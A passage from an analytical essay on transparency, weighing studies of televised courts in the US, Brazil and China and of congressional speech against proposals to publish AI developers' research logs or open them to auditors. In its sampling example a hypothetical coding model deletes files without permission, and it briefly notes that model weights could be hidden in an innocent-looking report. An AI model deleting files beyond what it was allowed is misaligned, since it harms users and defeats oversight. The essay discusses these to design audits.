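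The researchers analysed speeches in Congress from 1973 to 2012 to look for posturing. They scored 3,000 phrases by how strongly each was associated with one party, so "partial birth abortion" counted as divisive and "federal highway administration" did not. Senators serve six-year terms that end in different years, so the researchers could compare the same senator's speeches at different distances from an election. Senators' language became more divisive as their own elections approached. Members of the House also spoke more divisively when local news covered them more heavily, though the researchers consider this evidence less conclusive.

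Only the House result bears directly on visibility, since senators' speeches were public throughout. The Senate result is about elections. Both results are based on speeches, and scholars disagree about how closely speeches in Congress track politicians' work on policy.

### The defence of open doors

*Why Critics of Transparency Are Wrong*, a Brookings Institution paper by Gary Bass, Danielle Brian and Norm Eisen, argued that secrecy has failures of its own and that critics blame openness for problems with other causes, including gridlock in Congress. Binder responded in *The Limits of Legislative Transparency* that she and Lee had never said openness caused gridlock. They had claimed that secrecy, along with other tools, could make a negotiation more likely to succeed.

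That much more modest claim is compatible with most of what Bass, Brian and Eisen say. Members of Congress already meet privately in party caucuses and informal conversations, so a lack of privacy can't be the only thing stopping them from making deals. The failed budget talks of 2011 are ambiguous for the same reason. Leaks hurt them, but when a deal collapses after supporters hear about it, they may have had good reason to oppose it.

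The Astral Codex Ten review shows how easily critics can blame openness for too much. The anonymous reviewer notes that Congress opened its committees in the early 1970s, then presents graphs of political polarisation, imprisonment and the volume of federal regulation, all of which rose from around that time. But many other things changed in the 1970s, and the review does not compare Congress with a legislature that stayed closed. This part of the argument is the reviewer's own, not Kogelmann's.

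Beth Noveck, in *Transparency is not just television*, thinks Bass, Brian and Eisen were too gentle. She argues that Congress has no real transparency to blame. Television, she says, shows the public a spectacle but not the information people would need to help improve a policy. If she is right, grandstanding on camera is a reason to publish better documents and a weak argument against openness in general. But Prat's argument would apply to documents too, if they reveal a decision before anyone can tell whether it was wise.

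### What a watched AI developer would do

The AI Futures Project wants research records to become public almost immediately. By Prat's reasoning, this should do little harm when results arrive quickly. An engineer who predicts that a change will make a model faster will be proved right or wrong within days, so she has good reason to write down what she thinks. A researcher who suspects a model would behave dangerously in a rare situation might wait years for an answer. If readers expect competent researchers to find the model safe, she is in the same position as the adviser who sees B.

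The pressure could also run the other way. If readers of the logs think every serious researcher is alarmed, a researcher who finds a model harmless may hesitate to say so. Either way, a public log would make agreement look stronger than it was. Hansen and colleagues note that reputations matter most for people with short track records, so junior researchers are likely to hold back more than senior ones.

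The theory of posturing suggests that a developer would spend too much time on questions that reveal its values. Customers and politicians may argue about whether a chatbot leans left or right, while everyone agrees that thieves shouldn't be able to steal the model. A company that publishes its work plans might therefore put more people on political bias and fewer on security. Secrecy isn't obviously better, since it could let a company that cared little about either problem neglect both.

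Bargaining would be harder too. A developer might be willing to delay a release if its main rival did the same, but its investors would see the offer before the rival answered. A large customer could also play the role of Kogelmann's lobbyists. If it asked the company to weaken a safeguard, public logs would let it check that the company had done so, although they would also let everyone else find out.

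Kogelmann's alternative, private discussion followed by published explanations, resembles what companies already do with system cards. But it depends on people with competing interests taking part in the discussion, and a company's employees mostly share an interest in its success. These theories apply to an AI system itself only if its training rewards it for looking competent to readers.

Prat's model does support one part of the AI Futures Project's plan, outside testing of AI models, because it would reveal some consequences sooner and give researchers less reason to conform. Such testing would work for claims that an experiment can settle, such as whether an AI model deletes files without permission. It would do much less for a researcher who doubts that today's safety methods will still work on a far more capable model, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet.

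## The case that the form of access decides the result

Prat and Kogelmann both criticise openness, but neither wants total secrecy. Prat objects to revealing decisions before anyone knows their consequences, and Kogelmann wants people who debate in private to publish their reasons afterwards. Their proposals lead towards a third position, that the effect of information depends on what people can see, who they are, when they see it and who selected it, not just on whether it is open or secret. A company might publish millions of pages and still mislead its readers, when ten well-chosen pages could have made it fairly easy to hold to account.

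### Showing the discussion or the reasons

The Harvard political scientist Jane Mansbridge argued in *The Fallacy of Tightening the Reins* (2005) that democracies need some transparency, but that every addition beyond an important minimum has a drawback. Officials spend more time creating a paper trail and less time on their work. Negotiators also need to show that they understand the other side's position, which is risky when their own supporters are listening. She therefore preferred to publish the facts and reasons behind a decision and keep the discussion private. US Supreme Court justices, for example, deliberate in secret and then explain their rulings in public. De Fine Licht and Naurin, in *Open Procedures and public legitimacy* (2010), use Mansbridge's later terms, "transparency in process" for opening the discussion and "transparency in rationale" for publishing the reasons.

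Mansbridge thought that the European Union's committees of national officials had produced reasonably good results because their members built trust in private instead of taking public positions, but she had no similar open committees to compare them with. *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* (Fehrler and Hughes, 2016) compared laboratory committees at three levels of openness, in which members held private information and had a reason to look competent. Openness made the committees worse at combining what their members knew, both when they talked and when they voted.

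The argument for opening the discussion is that published reasons may not be the real ones. De Fine Licht and Naurin note that a sceptical reader can always dismiss them as mere talk. Publishing the facts as well helps with part of this problem. If an AI company publishes its test results and the limit it set beforehand, readers can check whether the results support its stated reason for releasing a model. They still can't tell whether anyone would have acted on a worse result.

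An explanation can persuade people whether or not it is sincere. *Does transparency generate legitimacy?* (De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues, 2011) reports experiments about decisions in schools, in which people accepted a closed-door process more readily when the decision-makers carefully explained themselves afterwards. Full openness did better only when it revealed a respectful and rational debate. These findings are useful to officials who want public support, but they don't show that the public judged those officials correctly.

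Mansbridge limited her argument to officials who are generally competent and honest. In *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation* (2008), she explained that it makes sense to choose trustworthy people and monitor them lightly when they already share the goals of those they serve and have a reputation for competence and honesty that others can verify. Light monitoring is especially useful when their decisions are hard to predict and monitor. AI developers' decisions are hard to predict and monitor, but the developers' goals only partly match the public's, because they also want to make money and beat their competitors. Published reasons alone are therefore a weaker safeguard for a developer than for a court. Mansbridge also wanted two-way communication, in which people can question decision-makers, and a system card does not provide that.

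### Showing everyone or showing experts

Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, challenge the assumption that people who can see inside a system will understand it and can then control it. Their example is Google's photo app, which labelled Black people as gorillas. Its engineers had complete access to the design but could not say exactly where the problem arose. Even a full set of code, training data and test data would describe the system at only one moment and leave out the people and company rules that affect how it works in practice. Ananny and Crawford want investigators to examine the whole arrangement, including its users and owners, not only the software.

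Ananny and Crawford also argue that people learn about complex systems by interacting with them. The AI Futures Project partly agrees, as it considers direct access to AI models perhaps the most important form of transparency and much more informative than reading test results. Someone who reads a chatbot's code may learn less about how it treats distressed users than someone who spends a week talking to it. But Ananny and Crawford accept that looking inside a system can be useful and can prompt further investigation. Their argument shows that records are insufficient, but it doesn't justify withholding them.

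If seeing isn't enough, the choice of audience matters more. *Transparent to whom* concludes that nobody can hold algorithms accountable without a critical audience. Shen and colleagues recommend writing disclosure rules with journalists, academics and nonprofits in mind, because these groups can turn complicated records into information consumers can use. A customer choosing a chatbot has no time to study how its developer filtered the training data, but might read a newspaper's comparison of five developers.

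The best reason to give everyone access is that officials can't always predict who the critical audience will be, and may not want to invite it. *The Sunshine Fallacy*, an online essay that mostly defends private deliberation, describes how civil rights lawyers used South Carolina's official school reports in the late 1940s. The reports showed that Clarendon County spent more than twice as much on 2,296 white pupils as on 6,081 Black pupils, or more than five times as much per pupil. The figures became evidence in a lawsuit against segregation that reached the US Supreme Court. The school board probably wouldn't have chosen those lawyers as its auditors. The lawyers didn't need to watch the board's meetings, because the spending figures were damning enough.

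### Showing it live or later

People can act on a live record before a decision becomes final. *The Sunshine Fallacy* notes that records released months later may arrive after the government has spent the money or restricted people's rights. It also warns that broadcasting every tentative judgement during a financial or health emergency could cause panic. The essay suggests releasing different records at different times. The public would learn at the start who was taking part and what conflicts of interest they had. When the group made its decision, it would publish the votes, the reasons and the serious alternatives. Minutes would follow on a date fixed in advance, and an independent recorder would write them so participants could not remove criticism.

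Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, which began in 2016, combined openness and privacy more simply. Its 99 citizens heard experts in livestreamed sessions, then talked in small groups without cameras. Its recommendations helped lead to the 2018 referendum, in which 66.4 per cent of voters chose to repeal the country's constitutional restriction on abortion. The assembly shows that an institution can keep some conversations private in a mostly public process, but nobody ran a second assembly with cameras at the tables, so it is unknown how much the private talks contributed.

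Delaying a record's release may not make people more candid, though. Kogelmann expects them to speak for the record even if it will stay closed for years, and the Federal Reserve's delayed transcripts can be used to test this. AI developers also replace their models quickly, so minutes released after five years might describe the risks of a product no longer in use. On the other hand, a live log that revealed an unrepaired security hole would help attackers. A developer could reasonably wait to publish such a log until it had fixed the hole, as long as a deadline kept it from postponing the repair forever.

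### Showing everything or a sample

Complete records can hide things too. Ananny and Crawford describe organisations that answer a request for records with hundreds of reams of paper, so that nobody has time to find the incriminating page among them. A sample is easier to read, but it is more likely to miss a problem if the problem is rare.

Suppose again that a coding model deleted files without permission in 40 of 2,000 test runs. An auditor who reads 150 random runs has about a 96 per cent chance of seeing at least one deletion. If only 2 of the 2,000 runs went wrong, the chance falls to about 14 per cent, and the auditor would have to read about 1,550 runs to raise it to 95 per cent. Reading a small random sample is therefore a better way to find common faults than rare ones. A search of the complete log could do better if the auditor knows what a deletion looks like in the records.

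A sample can be far less informative if the company picks it. In this example, the company could publish 1,960 runs, nearly the whole log, without including any deletions. Companies have some legitimate reasons to choose, since they know which runs contain customers' private data and may know which examples best explain an unusual fault. An auditor could still draw the sample at random and let the company argue for removing particular runs, with a public count of the removals.

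Random selection also requires a complete list to select from. De Fine Licht and Naurin distinguish information that officials release from information that comes from a third party, such as a reporter or whistleblower. Officials who control the release can rearrange their work to suit what will be made public. When television cameras entered meetings of the EU's Council of Ministers, ministers started holding much longer private lunches beforehand, and the European commissioner Margot Wallström joked that "we are gaining weight". Swedish law makes so many official documents public that civil servants are in the habit of talking instead of writing. In 1994 a commission investigating Sweden's Cold War cooperation with NATO had to go to London for some of the most important documents, which were not in the Stockholm archives.

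An AI company could hide a worrying test by running it on a machine outside the logging system. Even a fair random sample of the logs would then be misleading, because the test wouldn't be in them. Whistleblowers could still report the test, and the company couldn't prepare for a disclosure it didn't expect.

### Three ways a disclosure rule can fail

Shen and colleagues describe three fallacies in laws about AI training data (the specification, enforcement and impact gaps), with examples of how each one arises.

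A novelist may want to know whether a developer trained a model on her book. California's AB 2013 requires the developer to say whether its data includes copyrighted material, but a "yes" is too general for her to learn whether her book is included. She needs what Shen and colleagues call membership access, a way to ask whether a particular document is in the data. Questioning the model is no substitute, because models can fail to reproduce text they were trained on and can sometimes reproduce a passage that was never in their data.

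Nutrition labels, which AI policymakers often cite as a model, have been weakly enforced in the US. When the Food and Drug Administration checked random samples of food in 1994, it found that 48 per cent of products misrepresented their vitamin A and C content. The agency and the Department of Agriculture both later stopped random checks, and from 1998 to 2008 the Food and Drug Administration won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. AB 2013 may be enforced no better, because it names no agency to enforce it and the likely penalty is at most $2,500 per violation. Developers also have a financial reason to stay vague, since honest disclosure might expose them to a much more expensive copyright lawsuit.

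After US law required food labels to declare sesame, an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, because companies were less likely to be penalized for declaring too much than for declaring too little. A label that lists sesame just in case is not much help to a person with an allergy. An AI developer could satisfy a disclosure law in the same way, by listing thousands of data sources or warning that its model might do almost anything, without changing how it trains the model.

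Some of these gaps may close with time. Graham notes in *Disclosure Dilemmas* that American laws of 1933 and 1934 made companies report their finances, but did not at first standardise the reports and left out railroads and banks. Investors found the reports useful, accountants and rating agencies came to depend on them, and Congress strengthened the rules after successive crises. Graham warns that such improvements can take years or decades. AI developers may not give regulators that much time, and a safety case is harder to standardise than a balance sheet.

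### Four options for AI research

The AI Futures Project considers four ways of controlling access to advanced AI research. The four differ in who could check a developer's safety claims and in how many of its algorithms would leak to secret projects.

| Option | Who can check safety claims | Algorithms leaked (rough estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Anyone | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | People inside the site, and the public as far as redactions allow | 47% |
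| Algorithmic security | Only people inside the site | 14% |
| Halting research | Nobody needs to, as there are no new models | No new algorithms to leak |

The estimate for total research transparency is below 100 per cent because some progress in AI comes from large datasets, many of which would not be released.

Under filtered transparency, researchers and their computers work inside a physical security boundary with American and Chinese auditors. Only approved reports, the weights of finished models and the researchers themselves can leave. The project expects most leaks to come from the researchers, who can memorise algorithms. The two governments could redact the reports lightly, making this option resemble total transparency, or so heavily that the public would learn almost nothing.

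Algorithmic security would also bar researchers and auditors from leaving the site or sending any information out, partly because someone could hide pieces of a model's weights in an innocent-looking report. People outside would therefore have to trust the auditors.

Halting research means banning AI research that needs large amounts of computing power. It requires the least transparency of the four, because inspectors would only need to count chips and visit buildings, not read code. In the project's scenario, the ban lasts about six months in 2029.

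The project prefers total transparency mainly because it values public scrutiny of safety cases and wants to limit abuses of power. It also thinks keeping algorithms from a determined government is extremely difficult. If its estimates are right, filtered transparency would give up most public scrutiny and still fail to protect nearly half of the algorithms.

Those numbers deserve little weight. The project says its members are not security experts and would like experts to forecast how many algorithms would leak and how quickly. Speed could change the comparison. If filtered transparency delayed the typical leak by two years, it might protect a country well even though 47 per cent of algorithms eventually leaked. But it would protect very little if the 53 per cent that stayed secret were minor improvements.

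### Can a small group do the checking?

The main objection to giving only experts access is that a small group is easier to capture, overwork or mislead than the whole public. The AI Futures Project imagines American companies training a shared political bias into their models. American auditors might be too busy to notice, or might not mind because their government shares the bias. Chinese auditors might also be too busy, or might not care.

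Capture also happens without a secret plot. *The Sunshine Fallacy* describes the energy policy group that US Vice President Dick Cheney led in the early 2000s. The group met energy industry representatives many times early on, and consulted environmental organisations later and to a more limited extent. A private company's auditors have a further problem because they may want the company to hire them again.

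Defenders of expert access reply that other industries have learned to manage these conflicts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for independent auditors who publish their conflicts of interest, disclose any financial ties to the company and wait for a period before moving between auditor and company. It would also restrict the other services auditors can sell to companies they audit. Financial auditing already uses these measures. They should reduce capture, but they do not give an overworked auditor more time or reveal what a company has left out.

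Hiring more auditors would help with the workload, but more people would then leave the site knowing the algorithms, so filtered transparency gradually loses its main advantage as the group grows. To avoid being misled, auditors could choose their own random samples and search the logs without telling the company what they were looking for. Outside customers could still use the finished models under filtered transparency, and so could check some of the auditors' conclusions. If an auditor reported that a model never deleted files without permission, one customer who found a folder missing after using it could raise doubts about the report.

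This reply is fairly convincing for faults that auditors know to look for or that customers will eventually run into. It is much weaker for faults that nobody has thought of and that appear only during research, when only people inside the site can see them. Opening the logs to everyone would help most with those faults, but outsiders are also least likely to understand what the logs show in those cases.

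### What each choice risks

The choices about access affect one another, and each option guards against one failure while making another more likely. An auditor's random sample of records is worth little if managers can have their awkward conversations off the record. A live feed of official reasons gives the public the same information as a press release, only sooner.

| Choice | Failure it guards against | Failure it invites |
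|---|---|---|
| Show discussions | Invented reasons | Speeches and unspoken doubts |
| Show facts and reasons | Loss of candor | Respectable reasons replacing real ones |
| Admit everyone | Capture of a small group | Leaks and misreading |
| Admit only auditors | Leaks and misreading | Capture, overwork and blind spots |
| Publish live | Warnings that come too late | Constant attention to the audience |
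| Publish later | Panic over tentative ideas | Records that arrive after the harm |
| Release everything | Missing a rare fault | More material than anyone can read |
| Release a sample | More material than anyone can read | Missing a rare fault |
| Let the company pick | Exposure of private data | Cherry-picking |
| Pick at random | Cherry-picking | Work moving off the record |

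## What happened when courts were broadcast

Researchers in the United States, Brazil and China have studied how cameras in court affect judges, lawyers, witnesses and the parties to a case, including whether they make judges hold back, as Justice Souter said they did to him. Some researchers asked participants what they had noticed, others measured what people said or how judges ruled, and one team randomly chose which trials a court would broadcast.

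### Asking the people in the room

Most US state courts allow cameras under some conditions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Video Broadcasting from the Federal Courts*. The federal courts have been more cautious, but they have run two pilot programmes, both limited to civil cases.

From 1991, news organisations could apply to film in six federal trial courts and two appeals courts. *Electronic Media Coverage of Federal Civil Proceedings* (Johnson and Krafka, 1994) evaluated the first two years, in which the media covered 147 cases. Judges were neutral about cameras at first and became more favourable with experience. Judges and lawyers who had worked in front of the cameras generally reported little or no effect.

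Johnson and Krafka warned that they had measured perceptions, not actual effects. Measuring the effects on witnesses and jurors would have meant comparing filmed cases with unfilmed ones, and they thought too few cases would interest the media to make that possible. They also decided against questioning witnesses and jurors, most of whom had little experience of courts. A witness who has never been in a courtroom may blame the camera for nervousness that the courtroom itself caused.

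People could draw opposite conclusions from such indirect evidence. The Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, rejected wider use of cameras in September 1994, according to the Columbia Law Review article *Judges on Demand*. Court papers from *Dennis Hollingsworth, et al v. USDCSF, et al* include later testimony from a witness for the Conference, who said that people often behave differently when they know thousands are watching and based this view on the 1994 evaluation.

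In the second pilot, from 2011 to 2015, the courts ran the cameras themselves and posted the recordings online. Everyone involved had to consent. The courts offered to record 1,512 proceedings, obtained consent for 228 and posted 158. *Video Recording Courtroom Proceedings in United States District Courts* (Johnson, Krafka and Stienstra, 2016) surveyed judges in the 14 pilot courts, whether or not they had recorded anything, and lawyers from the recorded proceedings. It received answers from 110 judges and 181 lawyers.

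The judges and lawyers disagreed most about the lawyers. Of the judges, 45 per cent thought recording made lawyers more theatrical to a moderate or great extent, but only 9 per cent of the lawyers agreed. People may notice a performance more easily in others than in themselves, although some of the judges had never recorded a proceeding and were only guessing. The two groups agreed more about preparation, which 37 per cent of judges and 30 per cent of lawyers thought had improved to at least a moderate extent. Few people in either group thought judges became theatrical, and 81 per cent of judges said cameras did little or nothing to make judges avoid unpopular decisions. When Johnson and colleagues interviewed judges who had presided over recorded proceedings, 23 of the 29 who answered the question had noticed no significant effect on anyone.

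Several lawyers said that they had hardly noticed the cameras, and one judge, who left the consent forms to others, did not know when they were on. People are unlikely to perform for a camera they have forgotten. The pilot therefore shows that volunteers noticed little when courts recorded them discreetly, but it does not show that an unwilling witness in a notorious case would be unaffected. Three of the courts have continued on the same terms, according to U.S. Courts, the federal courts' website, so their new recordings will also come from volunteers.

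### Brazil's televised deliberations

The American pilots covered hearings and trials, whereas Brazil's Supreme Federal Court also shows its justices deliberating and voting. In *Television and Judicial Behavior*, Lopes (2018) asked whether justices on television would act like politicians or like members of an expert committee. He expected politicians to talk longer, because airtime is free advertising, and committee members to be more guarded, reading prepared remarks and arguing less.

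Lopes collected 1,678 of the court's rulings on whether laws were constitutional, from 1988 to 2015. The court televised all its full sessions from August 2002, so he had no untelevised cases from later years for comparison. He therefore compared challenges to federal laws, which affect the whole country, with challenges to state laws, which few people would watch. He assumed a camera changes a justice's behavior only when the justice expects an audience.

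He also needed the cameras to have been introduced for reasons unrelated to how the justices were already behaving. It helps that the court's president, Marco Aurélio, apparently introduced live coverage on his own authority. Another justice recalled him saying that he had not called a vote because he knew he would lose.

In this court a "vote" includes the written opinion that a justice reads aloud. The averages changed as follows.

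| Measure | Federal laws, before TV | Federal laws, after TV | State laws, before TV | State laws, after TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pages per justice's vote | 2.6 | 6.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Pages of discussion per case | 1.2 | 12.2 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| Dissents per case | 1.07 | 1.41 | 0.63 | 0.44 |

A simple difference-in-differences calculation gives an increase of about 3.9 pages per vote and 8.8 pages of discussion per case. After Lopes adjusted for the year, the justices involved, the type of case and other factors, the estimates fell to 2.2 and 5.3 pages. Both are still large for a court whose votes on federal laws used to average 2.6 pages.

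More surprisingly, after similar adjustments, the odds that a justice would dissent in a federal case roughly doubled relative to state cases. Dissents should have become rarer if television had mainly made the justices conform. A justice can also dissent to show viewers an independent mind, and an extra dissent need not change which side wins. Lopes did not test whether television changed which laws the court struck down.

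His comparison has two weaknesses. The first is that the court televised the state cases too. Lopes found signs that votes in those cases became shorter once they were televised, although the raw average barely changed, and he suggested that justices were saving their effort for cases with bigger audiences. If so, the estimated gap between federal and state cases overstates how much the federal votes lengthened. The audience would also have changed what the justices worked on, much like the politician in Ash and colleagues' paper who neglects the bridge to work on abortion.

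The other weakness is that discussions of federal laws had started to lengthen in the late 1990s, before the cameras came, so the two kinds of case may already have been diverging in length. Hartman and colleagues (2017) also found longer votes and discussions, but Lopes notes that they compared only the periods before and after television, with no comparison group. Their agreement with him adds little evidence because both studies rely on the same court and the same date.

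Researchers at FGV Law Rio interviewed 15 current and retired justices, and seven said votes had become longer. Cezar Peluso, who disliked the broadcasts, thought his colleagues had become less willing to change their minds. Roberto Barroso, who approved of them, said sessions had become less spontaneous and consensus harder to reach. If they are right, the justices became harder to persuade as well as more talkative, and a count of pages would measure only how much they talked.

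Some of the real discussion may also have moved off camera. US Supreme Court Justice Samuel Alito said he could hardly believe the televised meeting was the real one. Lopes's transcripts do not cover what Brazil's justices say to each other in their offices.

### From audio to video in the Ninth Circuit

When law professor Dane Thorley raised the idea that cameras affect judges, one American judge laughed. "I totally ham it up when there's a camera in the room," the judge told him, but insisted that this changed nothing important. Thorley described the conversation to TechBuzz News (2026) when he and two colleagues published a study that measured judges' behavior instead of asking them about it.

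*Performative Judging?* (Kaufman, Thorley and Williams, 2026) examined the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court for the western United States. The court began installing video cameras in 2014 and was filming arguments throughout the circuit by 2015. During the rollout, whether a case was filmed depended on its courtroom, and administrators said they had assigned courtrooms through ordinary scheduling. This was close to a random experiment, but the judges who heard filmed cases differed somewhat from those who heard unfilmed ones.

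The researchers studied 156 arguments, 86 recorded in audio only and 70 on video, with 17 judges and more than 17,000 utterances. The recordings did not label the speakers, so software compared the voices with samples of each judge's speech. Tumminia, Kuznecov and colleagues (2021), in *Diarization of Legal Proceedings*, had tested this method on US Supreme Court recordings and measured an error rate of 13.8 per cent. Random errors would mostly hide a real effect, but errors could create a false one if the video courtrooms also had better microphones, because the software might then pick up more of what the judges said.

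The software could not detect interruptions directly. Appeals judges are usually the only people who interrupt lawyers, so the researchers treated shorter and more broken-up speeches by lawyers as a sign of interruption. In some analyses, judges on video talked more and seemed to interrupt more often. This effect often disappeared when the researchers analysed all the judges together and adjusted for their characteristics, but it returned when they looked only at judges who had sat in hearings both with and without video.

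That narrower comparison is preferable because it compares each judge with himself or herself. Some judges talk far more than others, and with only 17 of them, a few talkative ones in the video group could be mistaken for an effect of the camera. But researchers who try many analyses will sometimes find an effect by luck. If someone runs 20 independent tests for effects that don't exist, the chance that at least one passes the usual 5 per cent threshold is about 64 per cent. The study also found that white and male judges interrupted more on video while non-white judges interrupted less, but the researchers called these patterns exploratory, and 17 judges are too few to establish whether they are real.

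If the effect is real, it is the opposite of what Souter described, since judges questioned lawyers more when they were on camera. The judges may have been grandstanding, or trying to make the legal issues clear to viewers. The study did not test whether video changed how judges ruled, and it compared video with audio rather than with privacy. A judge afraid of sounding foolish already had a reason to be careful when the court was recording sound, so opening a closed proceeding might have a larger effect.

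Thorley hopes to use newer software to enlarge the sample. The Ninth Circuit now streams every argument live, according to its *Live Streams and Videos* page, so he will have to rely on old recordings for the comparison.

### A random experiment in one Chinese court

China has broadcast trials on a larger scale than any other country. Its Supreme People's Court launched a national website, China Court Trial Online, in September 2016 and told courts at every level to stream their trials on it. All 3,517 courts had connected by the end of 2017. *Is Trial Fairness Affected in Live Broadcast?* (Tang, Liu and Bao, 2022) reports that Chinese courts broadcast more than ten million trials in about four years, while US state courts had broadcast 34,579 in nearly forty.

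Tang and colleagues compared broadcast and unbroadcast trials in one Chinese court. People spoke more slowly during broadcasts, which the researchers took as a sign of caution, but broadcasting had no detectable effect on decisions. They concluded that it makes people in court more accountable without making trials less fair. That interpretation is generous, because slow speech could equally mean that people were nervous.

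Two members of the team, Liu and Tang, then ran an experiment to test it, reported in *Live Broadcasting the Courtroom* (2026). They worked with a Chinese court for four weeks and randomly chose which trials it would broadcast. The experiment involved 85 civil, criminal and administrative cases, according to the HKU Bulletin's *Technology in the Courtroom* (2025), and all participants knew whether they were on air. The researchers analysed speech and behavior with audio software and by hand.

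The litigants again spoke more slowly, and their pace did not return to normal after the first few minutes. Their statements also became less informative, so the slower speech seems less likely to reflect useful care. A litigant may leave out a detail because strangers are listening, and the judge may never learn of it.

Judges and lawyers reacted differently. They became steadier and less emotional, and judges used more legal jargon. Liu and Tang found no evidence that broadcasting distracted judges, limited their questions or affected their decisions. They also found no evidence that lawyers talked more or played to the camera. Before publication, Liu had told the HKU Bulletin that judges and lawyers did not change their behavior at all, but the published findings show that they became more formal.

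Random assignment makes this experiment better evidence about cause than the studies in Brazil and the Ninth Circuit, but it covers only one court and one month, in a country where judges were already used to broadcasts. It is also too small to rule out modest effects on decisions. Suppose the court broadcast half of the 85 trials, and the side bringing the case normally wins half the time. The experiment would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if broadcasting changed the winning rate by about 30 percentage points. Detecting a change of 5 points with the same probability would take about 3,100 trials.

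### Six million judgments

A much larger study did find a change in decisions. In *Women in the Courtroom*, Chen, Chen and Yang analysed about 6.4 million Chinese civil judgments from 2014 to 2018 in disputes between individuals. About 4.6 million of them gave the litigants' gender.

Chinese courts divide legal costs according to how much of the claim succeeds. If a judge grants 80 per cent of what the plaintiff (the person suing) asks for, the plaintiff pays 20 per cent of the costs and the defendant pays the rest. Chen and colleagues therefore used the defendant's share of the costs to measure the plaintiff's success. Before the broadcasts began, women suing one other person scored about 5 points lower on this measure than men in similar cases. The gap was 3.6 points when the researchers included cases with several people on a side, and it shrank but remained when they left out marriage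 and family disputes.

Chen and colleagues could not simply compare broadcast trials with the others, because the courts chose what to broadcast. Higher courts typically set quotas for the courts below them and counted the results in the lower courts' performance reviews. The head of each local court divided the quota among its divisions, and the judge in charge of each division picked the cases, usually with automatic approval. These judges might pick simple cases in which the fair result was obvious. The researchers confirmed that broadcast cases differed from the rest in several ways, including the plaintiff's gender.

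To get around this problem, they looked at all the cases of a given type in a court, broadcast or not, and checked whether results changed as the court broadcast a larger share. Suppose a court handles 100 property cases in three months and broadcasts the 10 easiest. Those 10 will look fairer than the other 90, but if the cameras have no effect, the average over all 100 won't change. So if the average changes more in courts that broadcast more, the choice of which cases to broadcast can't explain it.

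The gap between women and men in one-against-one cases narrowed by 0.54 points, or about a tenth, as broadcasting rose from none to 10 per cent of cases, about the average after the reform. If all of this came from the broadcast cases, the gap in those cases must have narrowed by about 5.4 points, enough to close it. Alternatively, judges may have started to treat women better in other cases too, perhaps because they couldn't be sure which trials a colleague would pick next.

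A court that was improving for some other reason might also have been keen to broadcast. To account for this, Chen and colleagues predicted each court's broadcasting from the types of case it handled in 2014 and how much other courts in the same area broadcast each type, so that the estimate didn't depend on the court's own enthusiasm. The estimated effect rose from 0.54 to 0.89 points. They call the new estimate "only slightly larger", but it is about two thirds larger, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

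### Were the judges fairer?

The judgments offer some evidence of the discipline effect. Chen and colleagues used a language model to compare the facts each side presented with the facts the judge accepted. Before the reform, judges' accounts followed women's claims less closely than men's, but this difference shrank as broadcasting increased. Judges also cited more articles of law, especially when the plaintiff was a woman, and used less formulaic language.

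The extra effort looks small, at least when measured by citations, the easiest measure to interpret. A rise in broadcasting from none to 10 per cent of cases added about 0.03 citations to a typical judgment in a woman's case, or about one for every 30 judgments. A typical judgment already had more than nine. More attention to what women said is therefore a more convincing explanation than harder work in general.

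The litigants might have changed too. Chen and colleagues checked trials in which no litigant appeared, where only the judges and any lawyers could react to the cameras. The effect remained but was about two thirds as large in one-against-one cases and half as large in the full sample. The judges' behavior probably explains much of the result, although litigants may have contributed, and trials without litigants present may be unusual in other ways. The researchers found no sign that broadcasting had changed the proportion of women who sued or the strength of their cases.

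A smaller gap also doesn't prove that each ruling was more accurate. Nobody knows who should have won these cases, and a judge worried about looking biased might have favoured a woman with a weak claim. The closer attention to women's accounts makes this less likely. Still, in the main analysis about a third of the narrowing came from men doing slightly worse, but in a separate check men's results stayed steady and women's improved.

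### How both Chinese studies can be right

Liu and Tang found no effect on decisions, while Chen and colleagues, who studied millions of judgments, did find one. The simplest explanation for the difference is that Liu and Tang's experiment was too small. Even if broadcasting closed a 5-point gap between women and men, an experiment with 85 trials would be very unlikely to detect it. The experiment would have needed more than 12,000 trials, because detecting a change in the gap takes about four times as many as detecting an equally large change in everyone's results.

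The studies also measured different things. Chen and colleagues' main estimates show that raising broadcasting from none to 10 per cent of cases improved women's results by about 0.36 points and lowered men's by about 0.18. Because women brought only 31 per cent of these cases, the two changes almost cancel out overall. Someone who measured only how often plaintiffs won could therefore conclude that cameras made no difference, even with data on every case in the country.

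Judges in the experimental court may also have already adjusted to being on camera. If a judge had learned from a year of broadcasts to let women finish speaking, she would probably do so even in trials that weren't broadcast. This improvement would show up in a comparison of courts as they introduced broadcasting, but not in a comparison of broadcast and unbroadcast trials from the same month.

The findings on conduct fit together fairly well, since a calmer, more formal judge has fewer opportunities to brush aside a woman's argument. But the experiment also found a drawback that Chen and colleagues could not have seen in their data, because they read written judgments, which don't record facts a nervous litigant forgot to mention. Broadcasting may have led judges to listen more evenly while litigants told them less.

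### Who the judges were performing for

Judges may have cared more about superiors with access to the recordings than about the public. Chinese judges have 12 ranks to climb and regular performance reviews to pass, and their average age is 39, compared with 51 for US district judges. Chen and colleagues think this gives them strong reasons to behave well on recordings that could be used against them. Superiors, unlike most viewers, can also impose consequences, which are the last link in the chain of accountability.

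Chen and colleagues did not separate the effect of public viewing from the effect of superiors having a recording, so private recordings for the higher courts might have reduced the gap just as much. The Chinese result could therefore support giving AI companies' logs to an auditor with real power as easily as giving them to everyone. An AI company's staff also don't answer to government superiors who decide their promotions, so publication alone might discipline them less than it disciplined these judges.

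The effect of broadcasting also depends on the kind of bias. Viewers can usually see that a plaintiff is a woman and that the judge keeps cutting her off. Chen and colleagues warn that broadcasting may do nothing about bias that viewers can't see, such as favoritism toward a litigant with an undisclosed connection to the judge.

China later scaled back its court broadcasts. The judgments that Chen and colleagues studied end in 2018, so they cover only the programme's early years, when judges were still getting used to the cameras. Chen and colleagues thought that long exposure to scrutiny might make judges permanently more professional, even after monitoring ended. If so, women should have kept their gains after the broadcasts declined, whereas the gap should have started to widen again if judges were careful only while someone might be watching.

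## What happened when parliaments and a central bank were opened

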